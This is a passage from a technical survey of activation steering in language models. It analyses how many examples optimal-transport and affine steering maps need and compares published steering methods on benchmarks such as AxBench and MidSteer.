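The guarantees for these maps hold for the distributions used to fit them. A map fitted to a sample of labelled texts also fits the sampling noise, and the resulting error grows with the number of quantities to estimate. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the mean difference consists of 4,096 numbers, and a separate affine map for each coordinate has 8,192 parameters in total. The Gaussian map requires two covariance matrices, each with about 8.4 million distinct entries.

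### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

The deviations of $n$ examples from their sample mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions, and the sample covariance has zero variance in every direction perpendicular to them. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero along at least 3,097 principal axes. The Gaussian map can't be computed from this estimate because it contains $S^{-1/2}$, which divides the deviation along each principal axis by the standard deviation along that axis, and here that would mean dividing by zero.

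With Gaussian data, 4,097 examples make the matrix invertible, but the resulting map is useless. Suppose the true source and target covariances are both the identity, and we know the target's exactly. The correct matrix $W$ is then the identity. The smallest eigenvalue of the source's sample covariance should be 1 but is typically about 0.00000002, so the estimated map stretches one direction by a factor of several thousand. The fitting examples hardly vary in that direction, so the stretch gives them exactly the target's variance. New source states vary as much in that direction as in any other, so the map sends them far outside the target cloud.

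The problem lessens slowly as the sample grows. If all true variances are 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the sample eigenvalues for $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates roughly between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For $d = 4{,}096$ and 8,192 examples, this range is 0.09 to 2.9, so the estimated map stretches some directions by a factor of 3.4 and shrinks others to 0.59 of their width. The map gives new states twice the target's variance. With 40,960 examples, their variance is still 11% too high.

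### How many examples each map needs

To compare the maps, suppose that both classes have the same Gaussian distribution, so that the correct map leaves every state in place. We fit each map to $n$ examples per class and measure how far it moves new states. If all variances are 1 and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the Gaussian map's matrix is approximately $I + \tfrac12(\hat S' - \hat S)$, where $\hat S$ and $\hat S'$ are the two sample covariances. Each off-diagonal entry of a sample covariance has variance $1/n$ and each diagonal entry $2/n$. Adding up these errors and those of the two means gives

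$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat T(h) - h\|^2 \approx \frac{2}{n} + \frac{d+1}{2n}.$$

The first term is the error of the mean shift. The second comes from the covariances and is about 1,000 times as large when $d = 4{,}096$. The table lists the number of examples per class needed to reduce the average squared error to 1% of the total variance.

| Map | Error as a share of total variance | Examples per class for 1% |
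|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | $2/n$ | 200 |
| Affine map for each coordinate | $3/n$ | 300 |
| Gaussian map, equal variance in all directions | $2{,}050/n$ | 205,000 |
| Gaussian map, variance along the $i$-th axis proportional to $1/i$ | $640/n$ | 64,000 |

The last row is probably closer to real hidden states, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Even in that case, the estimate requires far more examples than most steering experiments use.

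When the classes do differ in shape, the mean shift has an additional error because it doesn't correct that difference. Suppose correcting it would require an average squared movement of 5% of the total variance. With equal variances, the Gaussian map then becomes more accurate than the mean shift at roughly 40,000 examples per class. With fewer examples, the Gaussian map's sampling error outweighs the benefit of the correction.

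Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, proved a bound for data that need not be Gaussian. They assume that the distributions have light tails and that all eigenvalues of both covariances lie between two fixed positive constants. For samples of equal size, the average distance between a state's estimated and correct destinations is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

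$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(r_1, r_2)\; r_1}{n}} ,$$

apart from terms that depend on the chosen probability. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the effective ranks of the source and target covariances, meaning the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

They call this rate dimension-free because the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. But their condition on the eigenvalues forces the effective ranks to grow in proportion to $d$, so the bound grows like $d/\sqrt n$, as does the error in the example above. Their requirement of at least $d$ source examples also seems too weak. With only about $d$ source examples, the stretch in a single direction can cause an error of order $d$, while the bound is only of order $\sqrt d$.

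### Maps without a fixed form

A map that can take any shape is much harder to estimate. In the survey *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet first measure how well a sample represents its distribution. They use the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance (not squared) that points must move to turn one into the other. For a sample of $n$ examples from a distribution on the unit cube in $d \ge 3$ dimensions, this distance falls in general as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. Without further assumptions, no other way of estimating the distribution has a better rate. The Wasserstein-2 distance has the same rate for $d > 4$.

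If a distribution is spread evenly over the $d$-dimensional unit cube and the cube is divided into $2n$ equal cells, then $n$ examples leave at least half of the cells empty. Most of the mass in an empty cell has to travel a distance that grows with the cell's side, $(2n)^{-1/d}$. With a million examples in 100 dimensions, each cell's side is 0.87 times the side of the whole cube.

Matching individual hidden states is therefore almost arbitrary. If we draw two samples of 1,000 points from the same Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, all pairs of points are nearly equally far apart, with squared distances close to 8,192. The best one-to-one matching lowers the average squared movement by at most about 6% compared with random pairing, although the correct map moves nothing. So a large Wasserstein distance between steered states and a target sample doesn't show that steering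 failed, because a second target sample would be nearly as far from the first.

Smoothness helps, but not enough. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, determined the best possible rate for a map with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the source has a density on the unit cube that is bounded above and away from zero, that the target fills the same cube, and that the map's stretch in every direction lies between two positive constants. The average squared error of the best estimator, in the worst case, then falls as

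$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha - 2 + d}} ,$$

but never faster than $1/n$.

The proof of their lower bound shows where the exponent comes from. It divides the cube into $m^d$ cells and starts from the map that leaves every point in place. In each cell, it either keeps this map or adds a small bump. With $\alpha$ bounded derivatives, a bump can displace points by about $m^{-\alpha}$. This changes the target density by a fraction of about $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so $n$ examples carry about $n\,m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$ units of information about all the bumps together. An estimator has to recover $m^d$ yes-or-no choices. If $m^d$ exceeds the available information, any estimator gets many of them wrong, and its squared error is about $m^{-2\alpha}$. Setting $m^d$ equal to the available information gives $m = n^{1/(2\alpha-2+d)}$, and hence the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha-2+d)}$. *Minimax Rates of Estimation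 for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) uses the same strategy in infinitely many dimensions, with maps that are far apart but produce nearly indistinguishable target distributions.

The next table shows by what factor the sample must grow to halve the root-mean-square error at this rate, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Bounded derivatives | $d=2$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
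|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,024 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | $2.3\times10^{15}$ |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | about 3,600 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a map would need 2,047 bounded derivatives to bring the factor down to 16.

Hütter and Rigollet's estimator searches over wavelet expansions. In *Plugin Estimation of Smooth Optimal Transport Maps*, Manole, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) describe this search as computationally intractable in general dimension and show that simpler estimators achieve the same rates under suitable conditions. If the map has only one bounded derivative, one can compute the optimal coupling between the two samples and extend it to new points by averaging over nearby examples. For smoother maps, one estimates both densities and then computes the optimal transport map between the estimates.

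Deb and colleagues independently studied similar estimators in *Rates of Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps using Plug-in Estimators* (2021). Their estimators turn a coupling into a map by sending each point to its average destination, as CHaRS does with clusters. According to Manole and colleagues, the error guarantee for these estimators on smooth densities has half the optimal exponent, so guaranteeing the same error can require squaring the number of examples. Better estimators of this kind make the optimal rate achievable in practice, but they cannot improve on it.

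Maps between hidden states may be easier to estimate than in the worst case if the states lie near a surface of much lower dimension. *Statistical optimal transport* notes that the rate at which a sample approaches its distribution depends on this intrinsic dimension, not on the number of coordinates. Halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many examples on a 10-dimensional surface and about a billion times as many on a 30-dimensional one.

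### Fewer numbers, more bias

Restricting the map to a small family avoids these rates. *Statistical optimal transport* proves that if a family has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true map, the squared error falls almost as fast as $1/n$, under conditions similar to Hütter and Rigollet's. If the family does not contain the true map, some error remains however many examples one collects. Rodríguez and colleagues say that AcT gives each coordinate its own line partly because general maps are hard to estimate. This leaves the correlations between coordinates uncorrected.

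Principal component analysis keeps some correlations. At 768 dimensions, the number to which Singh and colleagues reduced the Llama 2 vectors, the Gaussian map would need about 39,000 examples per class for a 1% error instead of 205,000, again with equal variances. For steering, which needs the full state, one can correct the covariance in $k$ directions and apply the mean shift everywhere else:

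$$T(h) = h + (m_t - m_s) + U(W_k - I)U^\top(h - m_s).$$

The columns of $U$ are the chosen directions, and $W_k$ is the matrix of the Gaussian map for the $k$ coordinates $U^\top h$. The bias comes from the choice of directions. Principal component analysis selects the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones where the classes differ. For example, it would keep a direction with variance 100 in both classes before one with variance 1 in the source and 4 in the target, although only the second needs correcting. The map also leaves errors in the covariances between the chosen and remaining directions.

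Shrinkage keeps all directions but pulls each sample covariance $\hat S$ towards a simple matrix. Flamary and colleagues describe the common choice

$$(1-a)\,\hat S + a I$$

and used $a = 10^{-6}$ for their image data. Such a small constant makes the matrix invertible without controlling the noise. In a direction where the source sample has no variance and the target has variance 1, the map would still stretch deviations by a factor of 1,000. With $a = 0.1$, the stretch in that direction would be only 3.2, but the constant would also weaken real corrections. If the true variances are 0.04 and 1, the correct stretch is 5, and shrinkage reduces it to 2.7. As $a$ approaches 1, both matrices approach the identity and the Gaussian map becomes the mean shift. The identity is also a sensible target only if typical variances are close to 1. Otherwise, one should multiply it by the average variance.

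Cluster-based maps such as CHaRS use several means instead of a covariance. A map with 32 clusters stores 32 source centroids and 32 displacements, or about 262,000 numbers at 4,096 coordinates. Each centroid is estimated only from the samples in its own cluster, which is about 60 texts if each class has 2,000. With the 30,000 tokens per class in Makarov's experiments, it is about 940 tokens. The map does not correct differences in shape between matched clusters.

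Entropic regularization makes a coupling depend less on individual examples, and its bias is easy to calculate in one dimension. Let source and target both be Gaussian with variance 1, so the correct map again changes nothing. With regularization strength $\varepsilon$, the map to the average destination multiplies every deviation from the mean by

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + 16} - \varepsilon}{4}.$$

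This factor is 0.98 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.78 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.41 at $\varepsilon = 4$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the mapped states have only 61% of the correct variance, even with unlimited data.

Another option is to compare the distributions along single directions. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the one-dimensional distance over all directions. *Statistical optimal transport* shows that, for data in the unit ball, the Wasserstein-1 version has a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The same holds for the maximum mean discrepancy, which LEOPARD minimizes. According to the survey, the maximum mean discrepancy converges quickly partly because it is less sensitive to differences between distributions. A fast rate therefore doesn't mean that the full distributions are close.

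One-dimensional maps can also move the states. *Distribution Steering via Sliced Optimal Transport Control* (Ito and Dong, 2026), a control theory paper, moves the points along one direction towards their one-dimensional destinations, then repeats this with other directions. It proves that the averaged version of this procedure matches the mean and covariance when both distributions are Gaussian. But the procedure doesn't compute the optimal transport map, and progress is slow with random directions in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a full step along a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of the squared mean difference, so halving the squared difference takes about 2,800 steps. Using 4,096 perpendicular directions in turn removes the mean difference completely.

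### Computing time and memory

For the Gaussian map, the linear algebra takes much less work than collecting the data. Flamary and colleagues estimate that it takes $(n_1+n_2)\,d^2 + d^3$ operations, up to a constant factor, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sample sizes. The first term is for the covariances and the second is for the matrix square roots and inverses, usually computed by eigendecomposition. At 4,096 coordinates, $d^3$ is about 70 billion, which takes seconds on current hardware. The covariances of 205,000 examples per class take about 7 trillion multiplications. Running those 410,000 texts through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about $2\times10^{17}$ operations at 30 tokens each, and someone has to label them first. The states don't need to be stored, because running totals of $h$ and $hh^\top$ are enough to compute the means and covariances.

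The full fitted matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 34 megabytes at 16 bits per entry. Multiplying each token's state by the matrix adds roughly 8% to the computation in a layer of Llama 2 7B. The version that corrects only $k$ directions takes up less than 1 megabyte per layer when $k = 100$.

Coordinate-wise maps require sorting the $n$ examples in each class along every coordinate, which takes about $n\log_2 n$ comparisons per class for each coordinate. For 1,000 examples in each class and 4,096 coordinates, this is about 80 million comparisons, which take a fraction of a second.

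Coupling individual examples takes a lot of memory and computation when there are many of them, because the table has an entry for every pair. Each iteration of Sinkhorn's algorithm goes through the whole table twice, and weaker regularization requires more iterations. With 32 clusters per class, the table has 1,024 entries. With 10,000 examples per class, it has 100 million, which take up 400 megabytes at 32 bits each. Computing the distances for that table takes about 400 billion multiplications before the first iteration. With 205,000 examples per class, the table would take up about 170 gigabytes.

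## How far simpler affine maps go

In thousands of dimensions, estimating the mean difference takes far fewer labelled examples than estimating a Gaussian map. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that on most of 36 datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. A more complex map therefore has to steer better to justify the extra examples it needs. Much of the evidence on how well the mean difference steers comes from researchers who were not studying transport maps.

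### The mean difference on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as "words related to fishing". The concepts come from automatic labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without supervision to write each hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it. The model to be steered, Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters, wrote 72 ordinary responses.

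Each method then steered Gemma's answers to ten general instructions at 14 strengths. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept and the other five to score the method. They also measured detection, the probability that a method gives a text with the concept a higher value than a text without it.

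| Method | Detection | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference detects concepts better than any other method but steers poorly. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also adds one vector to every hidden state, but it learns that vector by training the model to predict the concept texts. A better direction alone thus closes about 80% of the gap between the mean difference and LoRA, without changing the shape of any distribution. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) reported a similar result from its own version of the test on the smaller Gemma, where a trained shift scored 0.867 and LoRA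 0.914.

The training data may partly explain the poor direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts with a concept and Gemma wrote all those without, so every mean difference also contains the difference in style between the two models. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start instead from the concept's mean minus the average of all the class means, which largely cancels what the concept texts share. They then project this vector onto the leading eigenvectors of

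$$A = S_t - r\,\bar S_n .$$

Here $S_t$ is the second-moment matrix of the concept's states around that average, $\bar S_n$ is the average of the same matrix over the other classes, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalize shared variation. The projection keeps the directions in which the concept's states vary more than the other classes' states do. The result is still a constant shift, but its direction now depends on the covariances.

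On 50 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 9B, this vector scored 0.84 and the mean difference scored 0.48. The vector scored 0.70 when its two settings were the same for all concepts rather than tuned for each. Xenos and colleagues also took about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from a single topic. The score then fell from 0.565 to 0.306 without the projection, because the vector pointed mostly towards the topic. It was 0.543 with the projection.

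The ranking of the other methods also depends on the concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched sparse autoencoder features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept only the best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting. But this selection favors concepts that the autoencoder represents well, and prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's concepts are often too fine-grained and that its instructions weren't designed to test them. AxBench also includes no Gaussian or coordinate-wise map, so it can't show whether correcting the shape of a distribution helps.

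### Where a constant shift fails

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the mean difference, using pairs of texts that contain the same question, one with the desired answer and one with the undesired answer. Among all constant shifts, the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between a shifted undesired state and its desired counterpart, because the mean of a set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them. The argument compares constant shifts only with each other. An affine map fitted to the same pairs by least squares never has a larger error on them.

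Im and Li then steered a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters towards seven behaviors, such as accepting correction and seeking wealth. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the desired answer averaged 71% with the mean difference, 56% with the direction of a linear classifier, and 53% with the first principal component of the pair differences. But the vectors had different lengths, so part of the gap may come from weaker steering rather than worse directions. The principal component had length 1, the classifier's vector was much shorter than the mean difference, and Im and Li multiplied each by at most 3. On open-ended questions, the mean difference had the largest effect for four behaviors and the classifier for three.

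Adding the mean difference moves source states to the target mean, but it also moves target states past that mean. When the model already preferred the desired answer, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behavior, while the classifier's shorter vector raised it by 1 to 12.

Braun and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) found that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly between inputs. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. Every phrasing of the training prompts they tried produced vectors that worked on average, but 29 to 43% of test inputs moved in the wrong direction, rising to about half on the six datasets where steering worked worst.

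Steering tended to work better when the differences within individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. Steering also tended to work better when the two classes were far apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

A richer map can help if the shift an input needs depends on its hidden state, as CHaRS assumes. But if two inputs with nearly the same state need different shifts, no smooth map of that state can help both. Low agreement between the pairs could have either cause.

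### Comparing methods at equal effect

A map that moves representations further usually changes the concept more but also makes the text worse. Comparing two methods at the same nominal strength can therefore be misleading, as the invented numbers in this table illustrate.

| Strength (invented example) | Mean shift: toxicity | Mean shift: perplexity | Richer map: toxicity | Richer map: perplexity |
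|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.2 | 0.15 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 10.6 | 0.10 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 11.5 | 0.06 | 15.0 |

The richer map leaves less toxicity than the mean shift at every strength. But the mean shift reaches a toxicity of 0.15 at a perplexity of 10.6, compared with 10.8 for the richer map, and a toxicity of 0.10 at 11.5, compared with 12.0. The mean shift at a higher strength is therefore the better choice for either target. Makarov compares CHaRS with the mean difference at matched toxicity, which avoids the mistake of comparing methods at equal strength. Plotting quality against effect over the whole range of strengths gives more information than matching at a single toxicity level, because the curves of two methods can cross.

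Increasing the steering strength can also eventually weaken the intended effect. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's attention to make it follow instructions better. Beyond a certain strength, both answer quality and instruction following got worse. Choosing the best strength for each concept, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids such settings, but users may not be able to retune for every task. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore tests each method at one fixed setting.

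Xenos and colleagues' experiments show how much the required quality can matter. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters towards emotions and personality traits. For each target, they took the strongest effect among the settings where fluency and task relevance, each scored from 0 to 100, both exceeded a threshold. The table gives the average increase over the unsteered models.

| Quality threshold | Emotion: mean difference | Emotion: Linear-AcT | Emotion: projected shift | Personality: mean difference | Personality: Linear-AcT | Personality: projected shift |
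|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 291% | 161% | 349% | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| 75 | 274% | 161% | 340% | 22% | 24% | 33% |
| 85 | 236% | 161% | 321% | 18% | 24% | 29% |
| 90 | 180% | 158% | 276% | 18% | 25% | 17% |

For emotions, the mean difference leads Linear-AcT by 130 points at the lowest threshold and by 22 at the highest. Linear-AcT's result hardly changes with the threshold because its strength is capped at 1, where the text is still fluent. The mean-difference vector could be scaled up to the length of the hidden state. For personality, Linear-AcT scores higher than the mean difference at every threshold, and at the highest it also scores higher than the projected shift. The personality averages at the highest threshold are less reliable because they leave out traits for which no strength met the threshold. Linear-AcT also acted on several layers and the two shifts on only one, so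 the differences do not isolate the effect of the transport map.

### One affine map for every input

The mean shift and the Gaussian map are meant for source states only, so they need a label or a classifier at run time. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, study affine maps that apply to every input, as LEACE does. They start from a common steering step that removes the component of a state along a unit vector $s$ in the direction of the mean difference:

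$$h \mapsto h - \langle h, s\rangle s .$$

They prove that this simple step is exactly LEACE when the hidden states have mean zero and identity covariance. Real hidden states have neither property, so the step generally moves them more than necessary, though it still removes every linear trace of the concept.

Removing twice the component reflects the state to the other side. The general version, LEACE-Switch, is the affine map $AX+b$ that moves the states $X$ least on average while reversing their covariance with the concept label $Z$:

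$$\operatorname{Cov}(AX+b,\, Z) = -\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z).$$

This swaps the two class means only if the classes are equally common. For example, suppose 10% of the numbers in a dataset have the concept and lie near 10, while the rest lie near 0. The overall mean is 1, and the map reflects every number about this mean, sending 10 to −8 and 0 to 2.

MidSteer turns one concept into another, such as horses into motorcycles, where most of the data may contain neither. With labels $Z_1$ for the source concept and $Z_2$ for the target, it again minimizes the average squared movement, now subject to

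$$\operatorname{Cov}(AX+b,\, Z_1) = \operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_2).$$

The solution requires that the source concept have some linear trace in the states. For two equally common concepts with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, it reduces to

$$T(h) = h + t(h)\,(m_2 - m_1), \qquad t(h) = \frac{(m_1-\bar m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\bar m)}{(m_1-\bar m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(m_1-\bar m)},$$

where $\bar m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the states. MidSteer therefore adds the mean difference with a strength $t(h)$ that it reads from the state itself. This strength averages 1 over the source concept and 0 over all the data, so the map sends $m_1$ to $m_2$ without needing a label at run time. If the target concept is rarer than the source, the source mean stops short of the line's end: it lands between $\bar m$ and $m_2$.

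The large matrix $\Sigma$ can be estimated without concept labels, unlike the covariances in the Gaussian map, and one estimate can be used for many concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples to estimate $\Sigma$ and 1,000 to estimate the covariances with the labels. But MidSteer corrects only differences in means, not differences in shape.

It also doesn't suit a yes-or-no concept such as toxicity. If the target is the absence of the source, the constraint becomes that of LEACE-Switch, and the map moves non-toxic states towards toxic ones. Another affine map, which applies LEACE and then adds $m_t - \bar m$, avoids this by giving both classes the mean of the non-toxic states, but the classes can then no longer be separated linearly.

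In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, all three maps turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. The table shows how closely the images matched the word "motorcycle", and how much images of cows changed. The measure of change, FID, is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians fitted to the image features.

| Map | Match with "motorcycle": horse prompts | Match with "motorcycle": motorcycle prompts | Change in cow images |
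|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Simple reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

The two reflections also turn motorcycles into horses, while MidSteer leaves them almost unchanged. For cows, most of MidSteer's improvement over the simple reflection comes from accounting for the covariance, which LEACE-Switch also does.

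For text, Gaintseva and colleagues steered a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters from toxicity to helpfulness. MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.309 at strength 3 and 0.281 at strength 5, while LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.344 and 0.346 at the same strengths. But a full switch corresponds to strength 1 for MidSteer and 2 for LEACE-Switch, so MidSteer steers more strongly at the same number. It is fairer to compare MidSteer at 3 with LEACE-Switch at 5. MidSteer still leaves less toxicity, and the two change the model's answers to MMLU questions by about the same amount. Both settings are well above the strengths at which the maps are optimal. The researchers did not compare MidSteer with adding the mean difference or with the Gaussian map.

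### Weighting the cost of a move

All these maps measure movement by Euclidean distance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, published in May, propose a different cost. Suppose the model represents other properties of a text as directions $f$. Moving a state from $h$ to $x$ changes its component along $f$ by $f^\top(x-h)$, and the average squared change over all such directions is

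$$(x-h)^\top M\,(x-h), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top].$$

Since nobody can list these directions, they replace $M$ with the second moments of the hidden states on ordinary text, $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$. This penalizes moves more heavily in directions where hidden states are usually large.

This cost can change which points an optimal transport map pairs. Let the source points be $(0,0)$ and $(2,3)$ and the target points $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. Under squared Euclidean distance, moving each source point horizontally costs 4 and moving it vertically costs 9, so the optimal map moves both horizontally. If $M$ is $\operatorname{diag}(9,1)$, each horizontal move costs 36 and each vertical move still costs 9, so the optimal map moves both vertically. Transport under the new cost is ordinary transport after multiplying all states by $M^{1/2}$, so the new cost can also change the Gaussian map and the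 couplings between clusters. It does not change MidSteer, and no fixed weighting of the directions changes the mean shift or LEACE.

It is uncertain whether second moments are the right weights. A step of fixed length may take the state far outside the data in a low-variance direction, while it is small compared with the natural variation in a high-variance one, which would suggest the opposite weighting. Nguyen and colleagues support their choice with correlations stronger than −0.9 between the cost and accuracy on six benchmarks. But they varied the cost partly by changing the steering strength, so any measure that grows with the size of the edit might correlate similarly with accuracy.

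The COAST method fixes the length of the state and its final angle to the steering direction, then finds the lowest-cost state that meets both conditions. It solves this problem separately for each state by gradient descent on a sphere, so it isn't an affine map. When $M$ is a multiple of the identity, the solution is a rotation towards the steering direction, so comparing COAST with this rotation shows what the new cost adds. The table gives the models' accuracy on six unrelated tasks, averaged over steering strengths, while steering changed how often they refused requests.

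| Model | All six tasks: rotation | All six tasks: COAST | Mathematics: rotation | Mathematics: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 72.2% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4% | 71.4% | 61.7% | 62.0% |

COAST and plain rotation differ by at most 0.3 points in average accuracy and by about two points or less in steering success. COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than adding a vector at the same steering success, but rotation probably accounts for most of that gain. Mathematics is the only task on which COAST scored higher than rotation for all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Each task has 100 questions, so these gains may not hold up on a larger test.
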